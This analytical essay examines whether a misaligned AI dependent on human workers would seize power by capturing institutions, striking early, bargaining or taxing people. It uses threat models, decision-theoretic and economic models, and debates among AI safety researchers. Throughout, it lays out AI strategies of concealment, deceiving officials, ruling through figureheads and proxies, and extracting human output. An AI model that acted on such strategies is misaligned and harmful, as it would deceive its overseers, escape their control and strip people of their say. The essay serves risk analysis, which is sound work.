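# Would an AI that still needs people take over by capturing institutions rather than by killing?

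## What would it mean for an AI to take over while it still needs people?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all decisive power over human affairs, against human wishes. Researchers disagree about how likely one is and what it would look like. The best-known picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful machine intelligence looks at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". In a much quieter picture, offices still open, courts hear cases, engineers keep the power stations running, and most ministers and chief executives keep their titles, but an AI system makes the decisions that matter and none of these people can overrule it.

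The two pictures differ over whether the AI still needs people. Yudkowsky's image belongs to an argument that a capable enough system could easily become "independent of human infrastructure". In his example, it designs microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, and talks an unwitting person into making the first of them. By the time it strikes, it no longer needs people. Yudkowsky gave a separate reason for the single second in another discussion. He expects such a system to hide every hostile act while its odds of success climb from 90 per cent to 99 and beyond, and then to act everywhere at once so that no human response can interfere. In the quieter picture, the AI can outmanoeuvre people but still needs them to keep its computers running.

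### Misalignment, takeover and dependence

A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. In a minor, everyday case, a firm tells an AI agent to reduce the number of unpaid invoices, and the agent marks them all as paid. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper about companies passing their own AI research over to AI agents, reports more serious cases in which misaligned agents have tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

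None of this amounts to a takeover, which requires a system that both seeks a great deal of power and can get it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales takes power to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent towards many kinds of goal, such as money or control of energy technology. Because power in this sense is useful for almost anything, some researchers expect goal-driven systems to seek it whatever their goals are. Bales guesses that AI systems won't seek it insatiably and regards the existing arguments as speculative.

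*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, counts as takeover only power that misaligned AIs seize, not power they acquire by paying or trading with people in deals they largely keep. On that definition, an AI that grew rich selling software and honoured every contract would not have taken over, even if it ended up owning most of the economy. Defining takeover as gaining power "against human wishes" gives nearly the same result, but less clearly, because each person who sold to the AI may have been glad to do so even though nobody would have agreed to the combined result. An AI that needs people will often be a borderline case, since buying what it needs is an obvious way to get it.

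*Dependence* is the AI's need for human work, institutions and infrastructure in order to keep running and pursue its goals. Today it is close to total. People run the power stations that supply data centres with electricity, and technicians maintain the cooling systems. Graphics processors, the chips on which most advanced AI runs, last about five to seven years, as the research group AI Impacts points out in a reply to Yudkowsky. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains anybody has built, and much of the skill involved exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, adds less obvious jobs, such as replacing fibre-optic cable on telephone poles. A person or company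 must also rent the servers, hold the bank account and sign the electricity contract, because the law does not recognise an AI system as an owner. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes to change this with "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would hold resources. It argues that courts could monitor and confiscate those assets, whereas misaligned agents with no lawful way to hold resources would gather them out of sight.

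*Self-sufficiency* is the point at which AI and machines can maintain and expand themselves without people. Cotra proposed a test for it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026: if everyone suddenly died, could the AIs keep making copies of themselves indefinitely? Even AIs that understood power stations perfectly might fail if people still did the physical repairs, because they might struggle to build the robots they needed before the grid failed. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years. Both expect AI's dependence on people to shrink gradually before it ends. Cotra thinks the degree of dependence matters a great deal, because once an AI needs only a few hundred or a few thousand people, coerced workers or willing defectors could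 be enough.

### The gap between power and self-sufficiency

A quiet takeover can only happen if AI becomes able to overpower people before it stops needing them. Bales calls the range of ability between these two points the "Goldilocks zone". A weaker system could not gain power over people, and a much stronger one would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from their anger.

There may be no stage at which an AI could dominate humanity but still needed people. Yudkowsky's argument roughly implies that any system strong enough to take over could also do without us, or soon would be able to. Bales offers two reasons to expect a gap. If abilities grow fairly continuously, AI should pass through the middle of the range. Abilities may also be uneven, so a system could seize power while people still did some useful work better. The current state of robotics makes this second case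 look reasonable. Lee doubts that robots will match human hands soon. He thinks an AI could make all of a society's high-level decisions, and direct willing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do those people's jobs at a sensible cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could hold robust control of the world while relying on humans for key physical tasks. These are informed guesses, and nobody has measured how wide the gap would be.

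*Institutional capture* means gaining real control of governments, firms or infrastructure while they keep operating, often under the same nominal leaders. Something similar can happen without AI, as when the founder of a family firm still chairs the meetings but a lender who could call in the loan decides whom the firm hires. An *overt attack* is an open attempt to take power by force or mass killing.

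*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, describes a hypothetical case close to capture. A defence ministry buys an AI system to run its military supply chains. The system begins rerouting supplies based on its own threat assessments, and when officials ask questions, it gives explanations that satisfy them. Within six months the ministry can hardly override it without disrupting operations, and the weakness becomes apparent only once fighting has started. The paper calls this "institutional compromise", which is broader than capture because it also covers systems that merely mishandle their access. Capture also differs from the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), in which humans lose influence as AI replaces their labour and thought, without any abrupt takeover.

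People could also use AI to seize power. A general who runs a coup with obedient AI systems has captured a government, but the AI has not taken over. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish a state that dominates the world through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from a superintelligence that escapes control and "might itself become the hierarch". The practical test is who could still call off the takeover. Under a dictator with obedient machines, nearly everyone loses their say, but society's direction is still decided by a human, who can die, quarrel with others or have a change of mind.

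It might be difficult to tell from outside whether a takeover is the work of people or of an AI. An AI with a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner, could make a human plot look like an AI acting on its own. A misaligned AI could also rule through a president who believed he was in charge.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three of the outcomes that public debate tends to group together as AI destroying humanity. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Civilisational collapse is a large and persistent loss of the organisational, technological and economic capacities that sustain global civilisation, and it is irreversible only if the survivors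 can never rebuild enough of them. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may remain numerous and prosperous. Similarly, an adult under a guardianship that no court will ever review may be well housed and well fed but unable to decide where to live.

A takeover also need not cause extinction. Redwood Research's notes include a guess, labelled very speculative, that about half of the people alive would die if misaligned AIs took over, and that the chance of literal extinction would then be around 25 per cent. According to the notes, humans would have lost power even if they did not go extinct.

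Sienicki and Sienicki describe any future state by its biological survival, its civilisational capacity and its human agency. A successful capture could leave survival and capacity about where they were while agency fell to nothing, and a death toll would not register it. The same point shows up in their arithmetic of risk. Write D for a civilisation-scale disaster, E for any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q for the chance of escaping all three once the disaster has struck. Then

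P(E) = P(D) × (1 − Q) + P(E without D).

A capture that killed few people counts only toward the last term. People who estimate the danger by listing possible disasters and asking how many would be final implicitly set that term to zero.

Bales's distinctions help to show why a takeover could be a catastrophe even if nobody died. He separates *domination*, in which someone holds illegitimate power over you, from *incapacitation*, the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, and from *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. An AI that still needed workers might incapacitate hardly anyone. Bales notes that it could direct human labour by becoming wealthy and employing people, and their daily lives might even improve. But they would still have lost their collective say in how civilisation develops, and if the AI held its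 power without regard to their interests, they would be dominated as well.

People who count this as a catastrophe usually rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Bales quotes. It covers extinction and any event that permanently and drastically destroys the potential for desirable future development. People who have lost their say for good cannot repeal a bad policy or remove a bad ruler, so any errors in the AI's goals become permanent. Bales adds that disenfranchisement also removes a safeguard against extinction, because people who care whether humanity continues now make many of the decisions.

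He mostly sets aside the question of how bad disempowerment is, and allows that some forms of it might be desirable. Someone who expects a wise and kind AI to take over may see no catastrophe, but a misaligned AI by definition does not fit that description. The argument depends mainly on permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dependence on machines, or a temporary loss of control, is not permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who alleges permanent disempowerment must explain why no realistic way back remains. A capture that people could still reverse would be a grave political crisis, but it becomes existential only past the *point of no return*, the moment after which people can no longer prevent or undo a takeover, whether or not anyone has noticed.

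### Three claims about dependence

Discussions of an AI that needs people often confuse three claims that each need their own argument: that dependence makes immediate extinction less likely, that it makes the capture of institutions more likely, and that it makes people safe.

The claim that an AI that still needs people would avoid causing human extinction has the most direct support, since killing the people who run the grid would risk what AI Impacts calls murder-suicide. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals that its shutdown would frustrate, and that it judges its needs correctly. It is a much weaker reason to expect the AI to avoid mass killing short of extinction, because the AI may need only some people.

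Needing people does not necessarily make an AI more likely to capture institutions. An AI that still needs people might wait, behaving well until it no longer does. It might also trade with them. Bales observes that nations often gain more from trade than from war, and that an AI that used force would invite retaliation, perhaps with other AI systems on the human side. Anyone who predicts capture has to show why the AI would prefer it to waiting or trading.

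The word "likelier" can also mislead here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you put the chances of early extermination and of capture at 4 per cent each, then cut extermination to 1 per cent because you are persuaded that an AI that depends on people is less likely to kill them. If those are the only two forms of takeover, capture's share of the total rises from half to four-fifths, but its probability is still 4 per cent.

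Whether people would be safe depends on how the AI would treat those it needs, and for how long. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models exchange between humans and an AI that does not care about them. Humans have *leverage* through what they can withhold from the AI or the losses they can impose on it, but bargaining guarantees them only what they would get without an agreement, which may be less than they had before AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) is more hopeful, finding that dependence favours AI behaviour that benefits people when people preferentially restore aligned systems after failures. In both analyses, the protection weakens as AI learns to manage without human help.

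## Does needing people rule out killing them?

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running too, since both sides can lose a conflict. The full argument has five premises:

1. The AI has long-term goals.
2. It can pursue them only while it keeps running, so it values its own survival.
3. It runs on electricity and chips that people supply, and nobody has written down some of what those people know.
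4. Until the AI has tried doing their jobs, it can't be sure that it could, so killing them would gamble its whole future on untested skills.
5. People would easily notice if it tried out those jobs.

So an AI that reasons well won't kill everyone before it has visibly learned to live without them.

The premise about electricity and chips has the best support. Cotra points out that removing people would still cut output by 100 per cent in every major sector of the economy, because even the best combine harvesters would sit idle. The think tank RAND reached a compatible conclusion when it studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND found that in all three cases the AI would need to aim for extinction, have access to key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive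 people, and be able to operate without human maintainers.

The Spectator reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long that need would last.

### Objections to the argument

One objection AI Impacts considers is that a very capable AI could work out how to run power stations and chip factories by itself. AI Impacts replies that it might, but that it couldn't be confident without practice. Better robots alone wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because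 thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings one particular machine needs. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a generally intelligent system could do a new task badly at first and improve by trial and error.

AI Impacts is right about current systems, but it sets the bar too high. An AI wouldn't need to be certain that it could replace its workers, only to have better odds than its alternatives offered. Those odds depend partly on how long its existing equipment would last. An AI whose chips last for years has some time to learn chip-making, but one that loses its electricity has no time to learn how to restore it.

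Another objection is that the AI could test its skills before it attacked. AI Impacts replies that it's much easier to notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. This is the weakest of the four replies, because it assumes that people would be alarmed by what they noticed. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI companies and chip-makers will race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. If a chip factory ran for a month without staff, its owners would probably present this to investors as a success. The AI could therefore test its skills openly as part of its paid work. However, each company would be testing only its own part of the supply chain, and the AI would still have to leave people alive until nearly all the parts worked without them.

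The AI might instead enslave or persuade the people who have the skills it needs. AI Impacts concedes that this could work, but thinks that winning over all the relevant people would be much harder than winning over a small or concentrated group. Estimates of how many people would be needed support this reply. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. Lee thinks that even a society in which AI directed workers through earpieces would need about that many, and that they couldn't all live in one place, since a material mined in Chile, for example, requires workers at the mine.

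No AI could plausibly threaten or charm tens of millions of workers one at a time. It would have to deceive or recruit only the much smaller number of people who decide what companies and ministries do. A technician who repairs a data centre's cooling systems works because an employer pays them, and need not know whose plans the data centre serves. The size of the workforce is therefore a good reason to expect an AI to work through the institutions that already organise those workers.

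The remaining objection is that the AI may not care whether it dooms itself. AI Impacts replies that people who fear a power-seeking AI already assume that it has long-term goals, and that survival helps with those. Without such goals, it would have less reason to kill everyone. This answers the objection well for an AI that kills to gain power, but an AI might kill for other reasons.

One reader commented that AI Impacts had made no effort to "think from the AI's perspective" and had therefore missed obvious partial solutions to the AI's problems. The reader agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, but asked how many more. The criticism is fair because AI Impacts treats the industrial system as something the AI must either preserve whole or lose, when an AI might manage with simpler hardware or keep only some of the workers.

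In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), one commenter doubts that people have any know-how that a future AI with good enough senses and hands couldn't recover, but expects the quickest and least resource-intensive route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. On this view, an AI would need fewer people for less time, but it would still need some. Another commenter objects that an AI able to kill everyone at once would already be independent. This is compatible with the AI Impacts argument, which is about what an AI would do before then.

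### Killing many people, or holding a small territory

Even if the argument succeeds, an AI with long-term goals would choose capture only if its other options were worse. Capture would require it to mislead or control many people for a long time, and any of them might notice.

An AI that still needs people could kill a great many of them but not everyone. The tens of millions of workers it needs are roughly 1 per cent of humanity or less, but those workers depend on other people to grow their food and train their replacements. An AI that spared every engineer could therefore still lose its power stations. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the human and AI populations can decline together when people's capacity to restore failed AI systems depends on how many people there are.

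Killing some people might work as a threat to the rest. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to RAND by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could occupy Dutch cities. An AI would need some equivalent. After the surrender, Dutch civil servants kept administering the country under German supervision, so in this case the violence led to a captured government.

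*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a global war between people who accept rule by a group of AI systems and people who reject it. A large part of humanity dies, and the survivors live pleasantly under AI control until robots make them unnecessary. Such a war would serve an AI better than capturing institutions only if it had armed forces that obeyed it, could fight without disabling the grid, ports and chip factories, and faced opponents it couldn't deceive or buy off. An AI that could still operate unnoticed would have little reason to start one.

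An AI might also leave most institutions alone and hold a small territory of its own. It would recruit human allies through money, promises or threats, and they would buy land and servers in their own names. Copies of the AI at the site would earn money, do research and expand until governments were unwilling to accept the losses from attacking it, much as larger states hesitate to attack some small countries. Officials might suspect that an AI was in charge, but people would legally own the site, and the scale of the threat could stay unclear for a long time.

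The main problem with this plan is the supply chain. The site could store several years' worth of chips but couldn't make new ones, so it would depend on outsiders being willing to sell them. An enclave would be a better strategy than capture if a few thousand people could run it, if it could buy or store everything else, and if nobody outside built a stronger AI in the meantime. Lee doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, even with millions of robots.

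The territory could also be a whole country. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI secretly rules one state through human leaders and spends about a year building robots there. It is most vulnerable to foreign attack during that year, and other AIs could use the delay to take over other countries. Ruling one state is capture on a smaller scale, and even the private site requires the AI to control a company or some landowners, so an enclave is better understood as a limited form of capture than as an alternative to it.

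### Striking early and rebuilding

An AI could kill nearly everyone before it could replace them, then rebuild from whatever equipment survived. People who think this is possible have defended it with a thought experiment. In it, everyone on Earth drops dead, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with its own solar panel and controls two robots. Each additional chip and panel the robots salvage can run another AI, and each robot they build speeds up the work. Solar panels can last thirty years, so the AI has time to relearn how to make chips. Since it has no competitors, it can use slow, simple machines that no company would find profitable.

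A sceptic replied that power grids would collapse within days and generators would break down within weeks or months, so the AI would run out of electricity long before it had built any factories. This is a serious problem for an AI that runs in large data centres, but the thought experiment includes solar panels so that the AI doesn't need a grid. When the defender pointed this out, the sceptic agreed that such an AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. The sceptic had guessed that without modern industry, AIs would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

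The two sides still disagreed about how much computing power a dangerous AI would need. The thought experiment shows that an AI could in principle outlive us without a working economy, but not that systems like today's most capable ones, which run in large data centres, would do so.

Even an AI that could rebuild would need a reason to take the risk. Let *r* be the chance that it could rebuild after killing everyone. Let *s* be the chance that it would reach an equally good position if it left people alive for now, whether by waiting or by working through their institutions. If the prize is the same either way, then it does better to strike early only when

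*r* > *s*.

AI Impacts focuses on why *r* is low. But *s* may be low too, for example if the AI expects its developers to delete it next month or expects a rival AI to take over first. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of rebuilding if it strikes. Striking would be foolish if it had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding by leaving people alive, but not if it had a 10 per cent chance. Striking early is therefore better than capture only for an AI that can run on little hardware, has some of that hardware off the grid, and is about to lose its other chances.

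### Waiting and bargaining

An AI with better prospects might do nothing hostile. People are already trying to automate the work AI depends on, so a patient AI could let them build the robots and factories that would eventually replace them, and there would be no plot to uncover. An AI with modest goals might never try to take over. It could earn money through remote work, pay for its own servers and have a stake in human society continuing.

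If the AI waits, its developers may retrain it or replace it with a successor that has different goals. Waiting is better than capture if the AI expects later models to share its goals, and if people will finish the automation without being pushed. Capture would be more attractive if an AI company paused its work, or if its next model seemed likely to have other goals. An AI that controlled the company could influence how it trained the successor.

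An AI could also take control early and delay the killing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes researcher David Dalrymple, who puts human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5 years away. He expects the loss of control to come through economic competition, "psychological parasitism" or both. On those estimates, humanity would survive for at least five years after losing control.

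Whether an AI waits also depends on what it expects people to do. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game between an AI and the human authorities. The authorities either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. There can be two stable outcomes, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both attack. Which one occurs depends partly on what each side expects of the other. If the AI's incentive to confront people, written Δ, is zero or more, the only stable outcome is conflict. Dependence on people should lower Δ, because the AI could lose the people who maintain it in a fight, while fear of an imminent shutdown raises it. The model is very simple, and real authorities wouldn't act as a single player, but it shows why an AI that needs people might still attack them if it thought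 they were about to attack first.

The AI might also bargain openly, offering useful work in return for electricity, chips and a promise not to delete it. One of the LessWrong commenters suggests that an AI smart enough to see that it needs people might do this, and that a strong enough one would more or less get what it wanted. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes a kind of bargaining that need not involve explicit negotiation. A failure to agree need not mean war either, because people could supply less labour or fewer chips instead.

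Bargaining openly, however, would require the AI to reveal that it had goals of its own while people could still switch it off. It would also be hard for either side to make a promise the other could rely on. A company that agreed to keep a system running might change its mind, and the AI would have less reason to keep its word as it came to need people less. Bargaining would work better than capture if the AI wanted something people could easily grant and if the law made their promises binding, perhaps through something like the proposed A-corps. An AI too powerful for anyone to punish could rule the people who produced things for it instead of bargaining with them, a case that *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) analyses.

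### Where the argument fails

The AI Impacts argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals. A system that cares only about the next hour loses nothing it cares about if the power fails next week. AI Impacts is right that such a system would have less reason to gather power or kill everyone. But it might still cause enormous harm as a side effect of a short task, or because someone told it to. A person who wanted mass death could supply the long-term plan and use AI only for the individual steps. The AI's dependence on people would then be a restraint only if that person cared about keeping the AI running.

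An AI with long-term goals might also overestimate its ability to manage without people. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every language model they tested was overconfident about its own success at tasks, and several of the leading ones became more so as they worked through tasks with many steps. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but poor because the estimates were too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an even larger error. After finishing their tasks, agents running on Google's Gemini estimated a 77 per cent chance that they had succeeded, when the actual rate was 22 per cent. Agents were usually better calibrated when told to look for bugs in the work.

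An error of that size could reverse the decision about striking early. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of getting what it wants by leaving people alive. If it believes its chance of rebuilding is 77 per cent, it will strike, even though the true chance is 22 per cent and it will probably destroy itself. These experiments tested older models on much smaller problems than running a power grid, and an AI capable of overpowering humanity might judge its own abilities more accurately. It would be unwise to count on this, because Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would succeed at, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

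An AI might not consider its need for people until it was too late. One LessWrong commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power. Later it needs maintenance and tries to call the people who do it, but the phones no longer work and nobody answers. The commenter compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. It might also happen sooner than a planned takeover, because the AI would have to be capable of great damage but not of looking after its own interests.

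Finally, an AI might understand that it needs people and kill them anyway. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide, and an AI could be vicious or erratic. Its dependence on people would still make extinction harder to cause, because it would have to keep running long enough to reach the last isolated communities. It might fail to do that, but billions of people could be dead before its power ran out.

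## How would an AI that lives off human work treat the people doing it?

An AI that avoided these mistakes, and took over while people still ran the power stations, would have to decide how much of what people produced to let them keep. Dictators make a similar decision, and economists have a well-known theory of how they make it.

The economist Mancur Olson (1993) opens *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* with a puzzle from China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed the people in his territory heavily and pocketed much of the money. He also used his army to fight bandits, and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people there apparently much preferred Feng to the bandits, even though he stole from them all the time and the bandits soon moved on.

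Olson explains this by describing Feng as a *stationary bandit*, a thief who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. A roving bandit takes whatever he can, because he won't benefit from anything he leaves behind. People who expect such raids produce little, and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit can steal from the same people every year, so he gets more in the long run by taking a predictable part of their income, which leaves them a reason to plant crops, build and save. He also gains by stopping others from killing or robbing them, and by paying for anything else that raises his tax revenue by more than it costs. Olson calls a ruler's stake in his subjects' output an *encompassing interest*. Most people lived under rulers of this kind from the early days of settled farming until about the French Revolution, and Olson credits much of civilisation's progress in that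 time to the rulers' encompassing interest.

The theory still allows a ruler to take a great deal. Olson's ruler raises taxes until any further rise would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. Suppose a tax rate of one-third brings in the most revenue. At that rate, collecting the last dollar shrinks the economy by three dollars. He loses a third of that, or one dollar, in other tax revenue, so he breaks even, and his subjects bear the rest of the loss. He also stops spending on public goods once an extra dollar adds less than three dollars to national income, although his subjects would gain from more spending.

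McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a majority of voters taxing everyone for its own benefit always redistributes less to itself than a dictator would, because high taxes also reduce its members' wages and profits. They also proved that a majority earning a large enough part of the country's income redistributes nothing. An AI that lived off taxes would have the dictator's incentives. If it earned most of its income by selling things to people, it would be closer to the majority's position, since it would lose sales as they grew poorer.

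Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water, and rejects the comparison to a wolf that preys on elk. A rancher also decides how many cattle to keep and when to slaughter them, so the comparison is not very reassuring for people under an AI.

### Taxing people or taking everything

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies Olson's theory to AI in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*. He imagines an AI that is far stronger than people, does not value their welfare and has no rivals they could flee to. It wants something they produce, such as zinc. In each period it can buy the zinc, tax people by taking part of it, or take all of it. Buying is always worse for the AI than taxing, because it would be paying for something it could have free, so it has to choose between taxing people and taking everything.

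Let *S* be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything. Afterwards people have no reason to produce much, so it gets a smaller amount, *s*, in every later period. If it taxes them instead, it gets *T* every period. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s*. The AI's discount factor, δ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how much it values the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, then 100 units of zinc next period are worth 90 units now.

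Taxing is worth *T*/(1 − δ) to the AI in total. Taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes people if

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

The numerator is what the AI gives up now by taxing people instead of taking everything. The denominator is how far its income would fall after it took everything. If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, the threshold is 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would get a discounted total of 300 by taxing people and 145 by taking everything, so it would tax them.

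Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to do this. Software has no natural lifespan, so almost all of an AI's existence could lie in the future. He thinks it would rule as a "rational autocrat" and might even limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax rate, so that people would produce more. If it enslaved people, it would still give them food, healthcare and education if these raised their long-term output. He adds that self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty to the extent that torture made them less productive. That condition matters because slave owners in the American South also had a long-term stake in the people they held, and whipped them to make them work harder.

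The claim about patience is weaker than it looks, because an AI that could last a long time may not expect to stay in control for long. Olson points out that a king who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, so his subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". An AI could run for centuries but expect its developers to retrain it next month. If it valued every period equally but had a 30 per cent chance of losing control after each one, its effective discount factor would be 0.7. With the numbers above, it would take everything. But an AI with a weak hold on power would have one reason to be more careful, since open confiscation could alert people still able to stop it. Thompson's model leaves this out because he assumes that nobody can punish the AI.

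Thompson also treats *s* as fixed, but it could rise if the AI learned to run the mines and factories it had seized without human workers. Letting *s* rise extends Thompson's model to an AI that gradually stops needing people. The table keeps *S* at 100 and *T* at 30. Its last column assumes that the AI values every period equally and holds back only because it might lose control.

| Income per period after taking everything (*s*) | The AI taxes people if δ is at least | Highest risk of losing control, per period, at which it still taxes them |
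|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 26 per cent |
| 28 | 0.97 | 3 per cent |
| 30 | it never taxes them | none |

When *s* is 28, the AI with a discount factor of 0.9 switches from taxing people to taking everything, which is worth 352 to it, compared with 300 for taxing. When *s* is 30, which is outside the range Thompson allows, the AI could earn as much without people as by taxing them, and would also have the initial 100. People are in danger before that point, because an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would switch once *s* passed about 26, even though it could still earn slightly more from human workers than it could alone.

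How patient the AI must be to meet these thresholds depends on the length of a period, which is roughly how long output takes to fall after the AI has taken everything. If that is a year, a threshold of 0.97 requires a very patient AI. If it is a month, the same threshold is equivalent to about 0.71 over a year, which is much easier to meet. People are therefore safer if output would collapse quickly without them, as it would in a power station.

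### How much a dependent AI would leave people

In Thompson's model, people lose less when the AI taxes them than when it takes everything, but how well they live under the tax is an open question. Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* examines whether they would be better or worse off than before AI.

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people get at least *x̄*, the share needed to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full amount, which measures the AI's independence. An AI with a θ of 0 can produce nothing without people, and one with a θ of 1 doesn't need them at all. The share that would make people as well off as they were before AI is *x*ₕ. People may need less than they used to, because AI makes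 resources more productive in human hands. If resources become four times as productive, *x*ₕ is a quarter.

Mohseni first asks when both sides could gain from working together, if the AI doesn't care about people and they can't harm it. He proves that this is possible only if

θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

Human cooperation is worth a fraction 1 − θ of the AI's full output, so the AI won't give up more than that to get it. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive and *x̄* is 0.1. A deal that benefits both sides is then possible if θ is below 0.75. If θ is 0.5, giving people any share of the full output between a quarter and a half would leave them better off than before AI and leave the AI better off than it would be alone.

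This result doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. If an AI becomes a thousand times more productive, it gains a thousand times more from human cooperation, but it could also produce a thousand times more alone. People can widen the range of possible deals if they can impose losses on the AI. At a θ of 0.8, a deal could leave people better off than they were before AI if the AI would lose more than 5 per cent of its full output in a breakdown. In that case, though, the AI would be better off if people weren't there.

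Even if a deal would benefit both sides, they may reach a different one. In Mohseni's second result, the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, which represents advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make commitments. It offers people the least that will keep them working or the least they would accept instead of a breakdown, whichever is more.

In the example, Mohseni's formula for human welfare is 1 − *e*^(−4*x*), where *x* is the share of resources people get. Before AI, people had all the resources at a quarter of the productivity, so their welfare was 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 0.63. Suppose a breakdown would reduce that by 60 per cent, to 0.25. The AI gives them a share of 0.1, just enough to keep the economy running, which makes their welfare 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 0.33. They accept because 0.33 is better than 0.25, but they live as if they had lost 60 per cent of the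 resources they had before AI.

This result is the same whether the AI could produce nothing without people or 80 per cent as much. An AI that depends more on people doesn't offer them more, because it already has what it needs. Dependence can therefore keep people alive and working while leaving them much worse off.

People do better if they have more bargaining power or a better alternative. If the two sides in the example had equal bargaining power and θ were 0.5, people's welfare would be about 0.63, almost exactly what it was before AI. If the AI had all the bargaining power but people would lose only 20 per cent of their former welfare in a breakdown, it would have to offer them welfare of about 0.51. People who could feed themselves and run a basic economy without the AI would be harder to exploit.

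An AI that had captured a country's institutions would probably have most of the bargaining power. It could decide what employers and ministries offered, and it would know much more about its workers than they knew about it. People who didn't know it was in charge would also have trouble bargaining with it.

The model depends heavily on *x̄*. In the example, if keeping a modern economy going took a quarter of all resources, people would be as well off as before AI even if the AI had all the bargaining power. A share that high isn't absurd, because chip factories depend on universities, hospitals and reliable food supplies, and engineers who are hungry or frightened for their children may make mistakes. But many people have done skilled work under very bad conditions, which suggests that the minimum is well below what people would consider a decent life. To test his results, Mohseni tried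 values of *x̄* from 0.01 to 0.3, a range he chose rather than estimated from real economies.

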